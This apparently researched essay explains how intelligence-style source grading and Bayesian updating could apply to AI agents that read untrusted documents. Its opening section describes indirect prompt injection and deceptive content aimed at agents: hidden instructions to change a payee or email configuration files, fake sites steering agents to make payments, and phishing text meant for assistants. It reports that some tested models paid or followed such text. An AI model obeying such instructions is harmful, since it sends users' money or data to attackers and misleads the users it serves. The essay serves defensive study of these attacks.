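# Source credibility grading for AI agents that read untrusted documents

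## How agents that read documents are misled and hijacked

Source credibility grading is the practice of recording how far to trust a source and how likely each of its reports is to be true. Intelligence services have long judged the two separately. They assess source reliability from the source's record, access to the facts and motives, and assess the information credibility of each report by checking it against all other available evidence. A grade records one or both of these judgements. Analysts grade because some sources are mistaken and others lie. Software that searches the web and spends money based on what it reads now has to deal with such sources too.

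An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as search, email or payment. The model only produces text. When that text names a tool, a surrounding program runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and lets the model continue. This loop repeats until the task ends. Retrieval is the part of the loop that fetches documents and adds their text to the input. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes both browsers that click through pages for a user and narrow programs that extract product data from shop listings in its category of web agents.

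The user's request and the retrieved page therefore end up in one sequence of text. Developers put markers between the user's words and the document's, and train models to follow them. But the markers are also text, and a page with the right wording may get a model to ignore them despite its training. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a report for the security company Signals Corps, makes a claim that is a little too strong, that nothing in the sequence shows which part the model should take instructions from. Khodayari and colleagues say more cautiously that many applications have no reliable way to preserve the boundary between instructions and data.

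*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a home-made test of how a web page becomes model input. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections, with an annual subscription of £52, and hid six instructions to AI systems in it. They asked for a new file, a shell command, a new task, an email of configuration files to an outside address, a second agent, and a message telling the user that the subscription was free. Programs that extract text from a page ignore its styling, so white text on a white background and a block that the page's code told browsers not to display both came through as ordinary sentences. Four of the six instructions reached the model in this way. The extractor dropped the other two, which were in a code comment and an image description. Saxton's agents gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none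 of them. Saxton welcomed the result but does not rely on it, since the next page will use different words.

### Instructions and data

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, sorts attacks on language models into four types using two distinctions. An attack is direct if the user types it and indirect if it is in a document the model retrieves. It works by instruction if it contains commands for the model, and by data if it contains false or slanted information.

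| | Direct: the user types it | Indirect: a document carries it |
|---|---|---|
| **By instruction** | Classic prompt injection: a user orders the model to drop its rules | Indirect prompt injection: a recipe page ends with an order to send bitcoin to a wallet |
| **By data** | Persuasive adversarial prompt: a user wraps a forbidden request in a story about a grandmother | Attack by content: a page promises free flights for life to anyone who sends bitcoin to a wallet |

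Only the right-hand column concerns an agent whose user is honest. Andrews traces the term "indirect prompt injection" to a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues. Schlichtkrull coined the term "attack by content" for the neighbouring case, which had received far less attention from people who build defences.

Two airline advertisements in Schlichtkrull's paper show that an agent can be attacked with information as well as instructions. Both offer tickets for £100. One also instructs the reader to ignore competitors, even cheaper ones. The other gives no instruction but promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. This is useful information if the seller keeps the promise, because the ticket then really costs £10, but it is an attack if the seller is lying. A filter that looks for commands would miss this attack. Schlichtkrull argues that the wording alone can't show whether the promise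 is true, since true and false claims can look the same. The agent also can't simply refuse to be influenced by documents, because a shopping agent that no offer could influence would be useless for shopping.

The table sorts attacks by method, but someone deciding how to protect an agent also needs to sort them by the harm they do. Two harms matter here. The first is a false belief, which here means that the agent treats a false claim as true in its later steps, whether or not a language model can really believe anything. The second is an unauthorised action, which is one that nobody with authority over the agent asked for. Authority is the right to give the agent instructions, and a source can be believable without having it. For example, a user may believe everything in a newspaper without wanting the agent to follow instructions printed there.

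Attacks by content usually aim to create a false belief, and indirect prompt injections usually aim to cause an unauthorised action, but there are exceptions. One of Saxton's hidden instructions was to lie to the user, and false content that contains no instructions can still lead to a payment to a thief.

### A purchasing agent and four documents

Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to find a supplier for forty water pumps and pay the deposit. The agent can search, fetch pages and send money. It reads a manufacturer's page with specifications and a price, a review in a trade magazine, some forum posts by people who say they own the pumps, and a fraudster's page posing as a discount dealer's.

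In version one, the fraudster's page offers the pumps at the manufacturer's price and falsely promises to refund most of the money after three days. The agent works out the net cost, finds the "dealer" far cheaper than anyone else, and pays. Every step follows from the company's request, since the company wanted the best supplier and authorised a payment to whichever one the agent chose. The agent chose wrongly because it fully trusted one false sentence on the page.

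In version two, the fraudster's page makes no promise about refunds. It contains a hidden instruction, invisible to human visitors, for any AI agent to change the payee on its next order to an account the fraudster controls. The agent may compare the four documents correctly, choose the manufacturer, and report the right price, but still send the deposit to the fraudster because it followed an instruction on a web page about where to send money.

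Checking whether the refund promise was true would have protected the company in version one, but version two may contain no false claim to check. Real attackers often combine the two, though, by giving the agent a reason to obey the instruction.

### What turned up in 2026

Several groups have now searched for such attacks outside the laboratory. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then validated the matches by grouping and manual inspection. The sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, and they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages from 285 hosts, or about eight pages in a million. Their published total of 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts also includes cases from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines on the internet,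 which the team queried for the same kinds of phrase. These additional cases show that the practice exists but cannot be used to calculate a rate. The team calls its figures a lower bound because a list of phrases misses disguised wording and most languages other than English.

Andrews looked at HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers do not show. In 217,097,223 responses from the September 2026 crawl, 7,959 sites sent a header meant for AI systems. Nearly all of these headers pointed to another file. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, 22 of which were pranks. A companion scan by Signals Corps covered llms.txt, a file in which a site addresses AI systems openly, and found two injection attempts among 113,457 sites.

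These attacks are rare on the open web, and most do not aim to take anyone's money. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, 8,469 injections are meant to make AI systems produce garbage, such as random numbers or endless repetition, 4,093 to keep personal or copyrighted material out of AI systems, 3,096 to make bots reveal themselves, and 1,521 to promote a product, a page or a person. Only 13 are meant to steal information. Google ran its own search of Common Crawl and published the results in April 2026. It also found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to drive AI agents away, with little sophistication in the malicious cases. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, from a small base. Some instructions to AI readers are well meant. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article from Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, opens by telling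 AI agents not to follow the malicious commands it reproduces.

An average over the whole web is a poor guide to what a particular agent will meet, however, because attackers choose where to place their pages. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which appeared around the start of July 2026, describes a site posing as documentation for a Python software library. Its makers filled it with keywords so that it would rank higher in searches by people or agents trying to fix an installation error. The page claims that a $3 licence key fixes the error. Text placed far off the visible screen contains step-by-step instructions for an AI agent to pay by card or in cryptocurrency, and the key it receives is fake. Human visitors see the same false claim and payment options. This is close to both versions of the purchasing example combined, with a lie about what the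 software needs and hidden instructions to pay. Zscaler traced ten code repositories linked to similar sites. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects that the attackers ask for only one to five dollars in order to stay within the spending limits that people give their agents.

Zscaler then built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it on the page in a sandbox with each of 26 language models. Four of the models made the payment. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but only in amounts larger than the one specified on the page, so there is no evidence that any agent outside the sandbox paid. Unit 42 found a comparable attempt, a script that tries to make an agent buy a subscription. It also found a scam advertisement with 24 hidden injections aimed at AI systems that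 vet advertisements, but knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed system.

A second site in Zscaler's report imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. To make models believe the fake is genuine, its hidden text instructs them to rank it as the authoritative DeBank address and includes invented evidence, such as a user trust score of 9.9 out of 10. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when the genuine DeBank site was among the pages they had to judge. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other web pages but not the genuine site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given the fake alone.

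Attackers can also reach their target directly by email, without relying on a search engine. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Barracuda described phishing messages that try to fool both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The recipient sees a password-protected attachment, while the assistant also receives hidden text that can make it present the message as legitimate or urgent. One invoice email told the summarising assistant to add a priority item about changing a vendor's payment details. This is nearly version two, except that an employee would send the money instead of the agent. The message in Barracuda's main sample came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it pass filters that judge mail by reputation. Barracuda gave no figure for how widespread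 the campaign was. Like Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks and Signals Corps, it sells protection against such attacks, so the counts these companies publish deserve more weight than the language they use to describe the threat.

In 5,200 runs, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing real injections. They report that the models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, without the code that would have shown the instruction was hidden. In six cases a model identified the injection and followed it anyway. Summarising is a mild test, since the model has no payment tool to misuse. In Andrews's trials, three Claude models ignored planted headers by default but followed them in seven of nine runs when the user's prompt told them to follow the site's directions.

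All of these counts cover instructions. The large scans look for phrases that tend to appear in orders to AI systems, and a false refund policy has no such phrases. None of these studies counted attacks by content, and a phrase search seems unlikely to find them. Such attacks are probably far more common than injections, since the web already holds many scams, fake reviews and pieces of propaganda written for people, and agents read the same pages. In Schlichtkrull's experiment, language models that received no warning passed most of the misleading documents on to users.

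The DeBank test suggests that knowing about sources can help, and the email from a respectable domain suggests that attackers can also use that knowledge against the reader. If the purchasing agent graded the manufacturer, the magazine, the forum and the discount dealer before using anything they wrote, would it be less likely to believe the refund promise? Would any grade stop it from obeying the hidden line about the payee?

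## The Admiralty Code and how analysts use it

Intelligence analysts write grades of this kind in a standard shorthand called the Admiralty Code. In a report marked B2, the B means that the source has usually been reliable and the 2 means that the report is probably true. The Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, developed the code during the Second World War. The US Army and NATO later adopted it. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) notes that NATO's 2016 intelligence doctrine still includes the code.

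The table below condenses the wording of a NATO agreement on intelligence reports. *Current Approaches to Automated Information Evaluation*, by Ulicny, Matheus and colleagues, gives the full wording. The "target" is the person, unit or country that the intelligence service is watching.

| | Source reliability | | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Completely reliable: a tried and trusted source | **1** | Confirmed by other sources: the report certainly comes from a different source than the existing information on the subject |
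| **B** | Usually reliable: successful in the past, with some doubt in particular cases | **2** | Probably true: nobody can guarantee that the source is independent, but earlier reports make the claim likely enough |
| **C** | Fairly reliable: used occasionally, and deserving some confidence | **3** | Possibly true: too little confirmation for a higher grade, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
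| **D** | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than not | **4** | Doubtful: tends to conflict with earlier reports or with the target's known behaviour |
| **E** | Unreliable: used in the past and unworthy of any confidence | **5** | Improbable: flatly contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts sharply with the target's known behaviour |
| **F** | Reliability cannot be judged: never used before | **6** | Truth cannot be judged: there is nothing to compare the report with |

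The letters and numbers are separate scales, and A has no special connection with 1 just because they share a row.

Suppose an informant tells a naval officer that a cruiser left port on Tuesday. If the report matters to anyone, the officer checks how often the informant's earlier reports were true and picks a letter. The officer then puts that record aside, compares the report with everything else the service knows, such as photographs, intercepted signals and other informants' reports, and picks a number. If the informant has never been wrong, but a photograph from Wednesday shows the cruiser at its berth, the grade is A5. The graded report then goes to an analyst, who may never meet the officer or learn who the informant is. Under NATO's agreement, officers should grade each item in a report separately where possible, because an informant may be right about the date of a sailing and wrong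 about the destination.

The code uses two grades because good sources make mistakes and bad ones sometimes tell the truth. If the officer in this example let the informant's good record improve the number to 2, the analyst would read A2 and count that record twice, once in the letter and once in the number. The grade would also no longer reflect the photograph.

F and 6 are easy to misread as the worst grades because they come last. In the US Army's wording, which appears in *Intelligence source and information reliability*, an E source has a history of invalid information, while an F source "may or may not be reliable" because it has no record. A first-time informant, for example, would be graded F but could turn out to be very reliable. Similarly, a report graded 5 conflicts with evidence the analyst holds, while a report graded 6 concerns something on which the analyst has no evidence,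 such as a new type of weapon. An analyst can usually put an E5 report aside, but an F6 report is a reason to find out more. A program that converted A to F into a falling score from six to one would therefore wrongly rank every new source below sources with a history of invalid information.

The label for grade 1 has changed. The older wording, "confirmed by other sources", describes the evidence, while NATO's 2016 wording, "completely credible", describes how strongly to believe the report. A report can fit the older label without fitting the newer one. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked what an officer should do when a few sources all confirm the same highly improbable story. Under the older label the story gets a 1, although a sensible officer might still doubt it.

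### Grading the pump documents

The purchasing agent's four documents show how the code applies to web pages. Suppose the company has bought from the manufacturer for years and has usually found its specifications accurate. It has consulted the trade magazine a few times, and has never dealt with the people on the forum or the discount dealer. *Source Reliability*, an online manual for analysts who track computer attacks, gives starting grades for web sources. Government advisories with named, accountable authors typically get an A or B, established security companies a B or C, and anonymous accounts and first-time sources an F until they have a track record.

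| Document | Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's page | The pump moves 200 litres a minute | B1 | Good record, and the magazine measured the same rate in its own test |
| Manufacturer's page | The seals last ten years | B4 | Same record, but the seals on the company's older pumps wore out in four |
| Trade magazine | The pump is quieter than last year's model | C3 | Occasional past use; nothing confirms the claim or conflicts with it |
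| Forum posts | The new control unit fails in frost | F6 | Unknown posters, and the unit is too new for anyone else to have reported on it |
| "Discount dealer" | Most of the price comes back after three days | F5 | No record, and the terms are unlike those of any pump dealer the company knows |

Grading claims instead of documents lets the agent give the manufacturer two different numbers. The manufacturer's B1 depends on the magazine having run its own test. If the magazine copied the flow rate from the manufacturer's brochure, the two pages contain only one measurement, and the claim could get at most B2. Likewise, if five more forum posts complained about frost, the agent could not raise the grade to 1 without knowing that five different people wrote them.

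The fraudster gets an F rather than an E because the company has no evidence of past fraud. The company's protection comes from the 5, which the fraudster gets only because the discount is too large to believe. A fraudster who offered a believable 8% discount would get F3, the same grade as an honest dealer who opened last month. The number grades only claims, so it doesn't apply to the hidden line about changing the payee, which is an order.

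Most pages an agent finds will come from sources it has never used. Ulicny and colleagues described the same problem in counterinsurgency, writing for the US Army. In their view, NATO's scheme assumes a fairly small set of sources whose records somebody can track, with new sources supplying only a little of the information. When most sources are new, most reports are graded F6, and nobody can infer anything from them. They also thought it unreasonable to treat all new sources as equally suspicious, since people are mostly comfortable making indirect estimates about an unfamiliar source. For example, a shopper who has never heard of a magazine can still see whether it names its reviewers and describes its tests, but the code has no letter for that kind of evidence.

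### How officers and analysts use the grades

Research on how people use the code starts with a US Army field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace described in 1968. According to Samet's summary of their results, fewer than half of the reports in the exercise carried grades. Of those that did, 87% had a matching letter and number (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), and 74% were graded B2. With so many reports given the same grade, it did little to help a reader sort one from another.

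A sound grading system would produce some of this clustering. If a B source's reports are usually true, most of them should be graded probably true. Samet makes a related argument against treating the scales as independent. When an officer knows only who sent a report, the best estimate of its truth is how often the source has been right. The clustering therefore doesn't prove that the officers were careless, but it does mean that the second character added little to the first, either because the officers had no other evidence or because they didn't look for it.

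Lack of time is probably part of the explanation. The army's behavioural science laboratory designed two flow charts that used yes-or-no questions to lead officers to the right grade. One followed the field manual, and the other included suggestions from instructors at the army's intelligence school in Oberammergau, Germany. Ringel, Baker and colleagues (1969), in *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems*, report that officers with the charts were no faster and no more accurate than officers without them. They concluded that intelligence staff did not have time for the scheme even when someone had charted the decisions for them. Samet describes a follow-up study by Baker and Mace, in which officers on an intelligence course graded reports that had a model answer. Their letters differed from the model answer about one time in seven, but their numbers differed about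 half the time. The number is the harder judgement, perhaps because an officer has to consider whether the sources are independent, how many earlier reports there are, and how well the new one fits the target's habits, and then combine the answers into one digit.

Unlike these studies, which looked at how people assign grades, Samet's own experiment looked at how people interpret them. The subjects were 37 army captains near the end of an intelligence course, 21 of whom had used the code before. They did the same tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, a captain imagined that the enemy would attack exactly one of two camps, and that each camp had a report naming it as the target. The two reports differed only in their grades, and the captain had to choose the one more likely to be true. In each of the 100 pairs, one report had the better letter and the other had the better number, as with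 A3 and C1. The captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

The captains also estimated the probability that a report was true for all 25 combinations of A to E with 1 to 5. Samet left out F and 6, reasoning that nobody could give a meaningful number for a grade that means "cannot be judged". On average, the captains gave A1 a 96% chance of being true, B2 81%, C3 60% and E5 14%. Dropping one step on the number scale lowered the probability about as much as dropping two steps on the letter scale. For example, A5 got 38% and E1 got 75%.

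The captains' individual estimates varied widely, though. For "fairly reliable" shown by itself, they ranged from 40% to 80%, and "possibly true" had the same range. An officer who writes C to mean 40% may be sending it to a colleague who reads it as 80%. The captains agreed much more on how to rank the 25 combinations. Samet compared each captain's ranking with every other captain's, and the average correlation was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement.

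Samet found that the probabilities each captain gave changed little over the two weeks, but they didn't always match the captain's choices. A captain who chose A3 over C1 in the camp task should also have given A3 the higher probability, and Kelly and colleagues report that this check failed in a third of cases. The captain had either given both grades the same probability, which leaves the choice unexplained, or given the rejected report the higher one. The great majority of captains failed the check at least sometimes. Evidently, a person can remember or reproduce the same numbers two weeks later without using them to make a choice.

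Only ten of the 37 captains treated the letter and the number as independent, as the army manual said they should. The rest expected an A source's report to carry a 1, a B source's report to carry a 2, and so on. When Samet asked whether they could judge the source and the information independently, 24 said no.

### The test with 74 analysts and 175 non-experts

Half a century later, Kelly and colleagues repeated part of this work with 74 intelligence analysts, 52 from Canada and 22 from the United Kingdom. About six in ten said they already knew the scales, and everyone had to answer two screening questions about them before starting. Each analyst saw six grades, with no reports attached. Four were the corners of the grid, A1, A5, E1 and E5, and the other two were either A3 and C1 or C5 and E3. For each grade, the analysts moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurate, informative and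 trustworthy information with that grade would be, how likely they would be to use it, and how often they would expect to see the grade. They answered the questions about accuracy, informativeness and use twice so that the researchers could measure how consistent each person's judgements were. The researchers then ran the same experiment on 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States, only 13% of whom had seen the scales before.

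Better reliability letters and better credibility numbers both raised the ratings, in both groups and on every measure. A good number raised them more when the letter was also good. An analyst who distrusts a source seems to discount even a good credibility number, although someone else has already checked the information against other evidence.

The comparison between A5 and E1 is the most useful because the source and information ratings conflict in both grades. A5 is a report from an excellent source that contradicts what the service knows, and E1 is a report from a worthless source but supported by other evidence. The analysts rated E1 as slightly more likely to be accurate, but their ratings showed no difference within the milder pairs, A3 with C1 and C5 with E3. The non-experts' accuracy ratings showed no difference within any pair. When asked how trustworthy *the information* was,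 however, both groups rated A5 above E1, apparently because the word "trustworthy" made them think about the source.

People and language models may rate a page differently when asked how far they trust it than when asked how accurate it is. Kelly and colleagues found that only judgements of accuracy reliably predicted whether people meant to use the information, so accuracy seems to be the better thing to ask about.

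Samet's captains put much more weight on the number than these analysts did. Kelly and colleagues suggest this may be because the captains had a plausible report to think about, of an attack on a camp, while the analysts had only the grade. The change of label may also have contributed, because "confirmed by other sources" gives a concrete reason to believe a report, whoever sent it, and "completely credible" does not.

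The analysts' consistency matters too, because a grade that the same person reads differently at different times is a poor basis for a decision. An earlier experiment by Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) found that people were more consistent when the letter and number matched, as in A1 and E5, than when they clashed, as in A5 and E1, but this result depended on how the researchers scored the difference between a person's two answers. People answer near the ends of the scale for A1 and E5, and the 2023 scoring rule tends to produce smaller errors for pairs of answers near the ends. Kelly and colleagues used a new rule that penalizes extreme answers slightly more. Under that rule, the analysts were least consistent on the matched grades and most consistent on the half-matched ones, such as A3. When the researchers applied the new rule to the 2023 data, the earlier finding disappeared.

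The new rule is biased in the opposite direction, so the reversed result may also be misleading. Comparing C3 with A5 and E1 is a fairer test, because people rate all three near the middle of the scale, where neither rule distorts the results much. In the 2023 data, people were more consistent on C3 than on E1, but the difference between C3 and A5 could easily have been chance. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right, so it would be a mistake to design a system on the assumption that people can't handle mismatched grades.

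These experiments measured whether people agreed with a model answer, with one another or with themselves. None compared grades with what later turned out to be true, so a group could do well on all three measures and still give high grades to false reports.

### Irwin and Mandel's criticisms

*Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (Irwin and Mandel, 2019) argues that schemes like the Admiralty Code hide the subjective part of an analyst's judgement when they should guide it. A grade such as B2 is one person's opinion in a standard format, which makes it look like a measurement.

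Their first complaint is that the terms are vague, and Samet's results with the captains support it. The official definitions don't help much. In the US Army's wording, C and D sources have both "provided valid information in the past", and the only difference is that the officer has "doubts" about one and "significant doubts" about the other. Standards can also contradict each other. Ulicny and colleagues mention a related military data standard in which "not usually reliable" means accurate less than 70% of the time. In NATO's agreement, the same words mean wrong more often than right. A source that is right 60% of the time is a D under the data standard but gets a better grade under NATO's.

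Irwin and Mandel also think that B2 is popular because it is safe, and call it the "accountability sweet spot". An officer who writes B2 presents the source as worth having and the report as worth reading, without seeming gullible. If the report proves false, the officer has less to explain than if they had written A1. The 74% in the field exercise fits this account but can't confirm it, because nobody knows how many of those reports deserved a B2. An experiment could test the account by having officers grade reports that the experimenter knows to be true or false, with and without their names on the grades.

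Another problem is that one letter has to cover everything a source talks about. A dockworker may be an excellent source on which ships are in port and a poor one on where they are going. The pump manufacturer knows its own prices better than anyone but has an incentive to exaggerate how long its seals last, and the B in the table above applies to both kinds of claim. Ulicny and colleagues point out a similar difficulty in comparing sources' track records. One source may correctly report that a certain man is in a café, and another that an army is preparing to invade. Each has been right once, so a simple tally would rate them equally reliable.

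Finally, the code does not record how the information reached the source. Suppose an honest informant passes on what a cousin heard from a guard. The informant may be graded B, but the truth of the report depends mostly on the guard and the cousin, and neither has a grade. Much of the web works like this, as when a forum member repeats a claim from a video whose maker read it in an advertisement. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (Kantor, Egan and colleagues, 2017) addresses the same problem in warnings about computer attacks, which organisations copy and forward to one another. It recommends that every warning state whether it is the first report of an incident or derives from an earlier one. An agent could use this modest fix too, provided that whoever writes the label is honest.

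### A probability instead of a code

Irwin and Mandel propose replacing the code with a numerical probability that the information is accurate. They want flexible guidelines suited to each case rather than one rigid scheme for all purposes. The guidelines would include a list of questions for analysts to ask as they evaluate information. For the dealer's refund promise, these might include who has actually received a refund and how the dealer could make money on these terms. Irwin and Mandel also want the people who collect information to work with the analysts who use it, and want both to revise the probability when new information arrives. Such revision would correct a weakness in current practice, where a report may keep its original grade long after other evidence has superseded it.

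The idea is older than their paper. Ringel and colleagues were already studying direct probability estimates as a quicker alternative in 1969. Samet recommended a single figure in 1975, after 21 of the 37 captains said they would prefer one scale to two. Samet also cites a 1970 letter in which NATO analysts argued for using numbers because people can write them by hand or enter them into a computer, and because they mean the same thing in every language.

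Using a number removes disagreement about what a word like "probably" means, but it doesn't improve the judgement behind it. A probability is only worth using if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the reports an analyst rates at 70% turn out to be true. Samet expected "formidable problems" in getting officers to give calibrated estimates and thought they would need training with regular feedback. Such feedback is hard to get in intelligence work, where the truth may emerge years later or never. An analyst who writes 73% also has hardly more evidence than one who writes "probably", and one of the security specialists whom Kantor and colleagues interviewed complained of "a false sense of precision" in most confidence ratings that rest on a single analyst's opinion.

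The case for keeping the code is stronger than its critics allow. Samet's captains disagreed about what the grades meant in percentages, but they largely agreed about which grades were better than others. That is enough for many purposes, since someone with fifty reports and time to read ten mainly needs them in the right order. Kelly and colleagues' non-experts understood which end of each scale was better with almost no training.

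The code also keeps the reasons for doubt separate, whereas a single probability merges them. A report with a 50% chance of being true might come from a mediocre source that nobody has checked, or from an excellent source that other evidence contradicts. The reader should look for another source in the first case and re-examine the contradiction in the second. Separate grades also make later corrections easier. If the company learns that the manufacturer paid for the magazine's reviews, it can find every claim that rested on the magazine's C and regrade it. If it had stored only percentages, it would have to work out which ones the magazine had influenced. Samet proposed replacing the double grade on each report with a single figure, but the service would still keep a running record of each source's reliability, perhaps with separate ratings for different subjects.

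Another advantage is that F and 6 let an analyst admit ignorance. A person who must supply a percentage may write 50% both for a coin toss and for a question they know nothing about. Samet worried that F and 6 also give officers an easy way out of a difficult evaluation. The grades probably do both, and a supervisor could deal with officers avoiding difficult evaluations by asking for a reason whenever someone uses F or 6.

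The people who exchange warnings about computer attacks had no standard way to express confidence when Kantor and colleagues studied them, and nearly everyone in the study thought a common code would help greatly. The study was small, with eight formal interviews, a few informal conversations and a panel of experts who voted on proposed practices, but the participants knew from experience what it was like to work without a code. They might have been just as happy with a common scale of percentages.

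Kelly and colleagues mention another code, by Icard, with three grades for the source (honest, imprecise or dishonest) and three for the content (true, indeterminate or false). It separates imprecise sources from dishonest ones, whereas the Admiralty Code may grade both E. The difference matters to an agent on the web because a liar chooses which false claims to make. An agent that compares pump prices can tolerate a forum full of people who misremember what they paid, but a single deliberately false claim about a refund can cost an agent the whole deposit.

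An organisation can record a letter, a number and a probability for the same claim. The officers in the 1968 exercise often had no time to write even two characters, but software that reads thousands of pages a day has time to record all three. It would need a rule for deriving the probability from the source's track record and the other evidence.

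## From grades to a probability, for one report and for several

Software that stores a probability beside every letter and number needs a rule to calculate it. Bayes' rule, which determines how far a piece of evidence should move a probability, can be used if the grades supply its inputs. Tucker argues in *From Unreliable Sources* that they more or less do. Tucker treats credibility as the prior probability of a claim, meaning how likely it was before this report arrived, given everything else the analyst knew. Reliability is the likelihood, which is the probability that the source would make this report if the claim is true.

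Analysts who use the Admiralty Code write the two values side by side, but they never multiply them or compare the product with a rival claim's. Readers therefore can't tell from the code alone whether a B4 is more probable than a D2. Tucker blames this gap for errors in both directions. Western services believed a source's story about mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq without asking how plausible it was beforehand. In 1973 Israeli intelligence held on to its prior and ignored human sources who warned that Egypt was planning to attack.

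### One report

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.05 is odds of 1 to 19. *Theorem for Prediction*, an article on the CIA's website, uses R for the revised odds, P for the prior odds and L for the likelihood ratio. The rule is then R = P × L, or in words:

odds after the report = odds before it × (probability of the report if the claim is true ÷ probability of the report if it is false)

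Suppose the purchasing agent gives the discount dealer's refund promise a 5% chance of being true. It then finds a customer review saying that the refund arrived. The agent estimates that it would find such a review 80% of the time if the refunds were real and 10% of the time if they weren't, since dishonest dealers sometimes write their own reviews. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. Multiplying the odds by 8 raises them from 1/19 to 8/19, which is a probability of 8/27, or about 0.30.

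Counting dealers gives the same answer. Of 1,000 dealers who make this promise, 50 keep it, and 40 of those have a review. The other 950 don't keep it, but 95 of them also have a review. So 40 of the 135 dealers with a review keep the promise. The review is good evidence, since it raises the probability from 5% to about 30%, but the promise is still probably false.

The agent can't use the 0.8 without the 0.1. If dishonest dealers also had such reviews 80% of the time, the ratio would be 1 and the agent should stay at 5%. Tucker's translation has a gap here, because a single reliability value doesn't show how often the source makes the report when the claim is false. A letter from A to F doesn't show this either. An ordinary track record doesn't help much, because it gives the share of a source's reports that proved true, which depends partly on how likely the reported claims were in the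 first place.

The number is also hard to use as a prior. Under NATO's wording, a report earns a grade of 1 when a separate source confirms it. Tucker objects that a confirming source is further evidence and doesn't belong in a prior. An agent that turned the 1 into a high prior and then multiplied by the confirming source's likelihood ratio would count that source twice. Besombes, Cholvy and Dragos (2012) point out in *A Semantic-Based Model to Assess Information for Intelligence* that, under the same wording, a report qualifies for both a 1 and a 5 if several sources support it but it contradicts information already on file. Bayes' rule handles this case because each item has its own likelihood ratio, above 1 if it supports the claim and below 1 if it counts against it.

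Most of the numbers still have to come from someone's judgement. If the agent had put the chance of a fake review at 20% instead of 10%, the answer would have been 0.17, and at 5% it would have been 0.46. The CIA tried the method on real problems, and *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an account of those trials, describes the work on the Middle East, the most complex of three studies, as less satisfying than the rest. Tucker replies that analysts don't need precise values when the evidence separates two hypotheses widely enough. That is fair, but one customer review doesn't separate them widely, so an agent should calculate a range of probabilities and check whether its decision changes within it. Some retrieval systems use source scores more crudely. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply a document's similarity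 to the query by a value for its type of source, which ranks the documents for reading but doesn't give a probability.

### Can a report be more probable than its source is reliable?

Tucker says no. A single uncorroborated source can only transmit information, so the probability of what it reports can never exceed its reliability. The proof starts from the other common form of Bayes' rule:

probability after the report = prior × reliability ÷ expectedness

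Expectedness is the overall probability of getting the report, whether or not the claim is true. The prior can't be more than 1, and according to Tucker the expectedness is never lower than the reliability, so the result can't be higher than the reliability.

The second premise is wrong. Expectedness is the average of the report's probability if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false, weighted by the prior. For any source worth listening to, the report is less probable when the claim is false, so the average is lower than the reliability. Suppose a forum member knows the pumps well and seldom posts. If a pump model has a fault, this person has a 50% chance of mentioning it. If it has none, they have a 1% chance of reporting one by mistake. With a prior of 0.5, the expectedness is 0.255, and a post about a fault makes the fault 98% probable, even though the source's reliability,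 in Tucker's sense, is only 0.5.

The ceiling holds whenever the prior is no higher than the expectedness. This covers the kind of case Tucker has in mind, where a source must name one item from a long list of equally likely ones. The chance that a given item is right then equals the chance that the source names it, so the two cancel and the probability after the report is exactly the reliability. The ceiling fails for sources that often report nothing but are rarely wrong when they do. For example, a register of product recalls may miss half of all faults, and an agent that capped its belief in a listed recall at 50% would be ignoring good evidence.

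Elsewhere in the essay, Tucker defines reliability differently, as the share of the original information that reaches the reader. This definition suits hearsay. If a source with a reliability of 0.9 received a story through a channel with a reliability of 0.5, the story reaches the reader with a reliability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. An agent could use this calculation for the forum member who repeats a video that repeats an advertisement, a chain that the code cannot record. The product is the chance that the message survives every link, which is a little lower than the chance that it is correct, because a garbled message can be right by luck.

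### A second report

Now suppose the agent finds another review that also says the refund arrived, with the same 80% and 10%. How much this review adds to the evidence depends on where it came from.

| How the second review arose | Its likelihood ratio | Probability that the refund is real |
|---|---|---|
| Its writer knew nothing of the first review | 8 | 0.77 |
| There is an even chance that its writer copied the first | 1.6 | 0.41 |
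| Its writer copied the first | 1 | 0.30 |

If the reviews are independent, the agent multiplies by 8 again, and the odds become 64 to 19. A copied review would read the same whether or not the refund was real, so its ratio is 1, and any number of copies leaves the odds unchanged.

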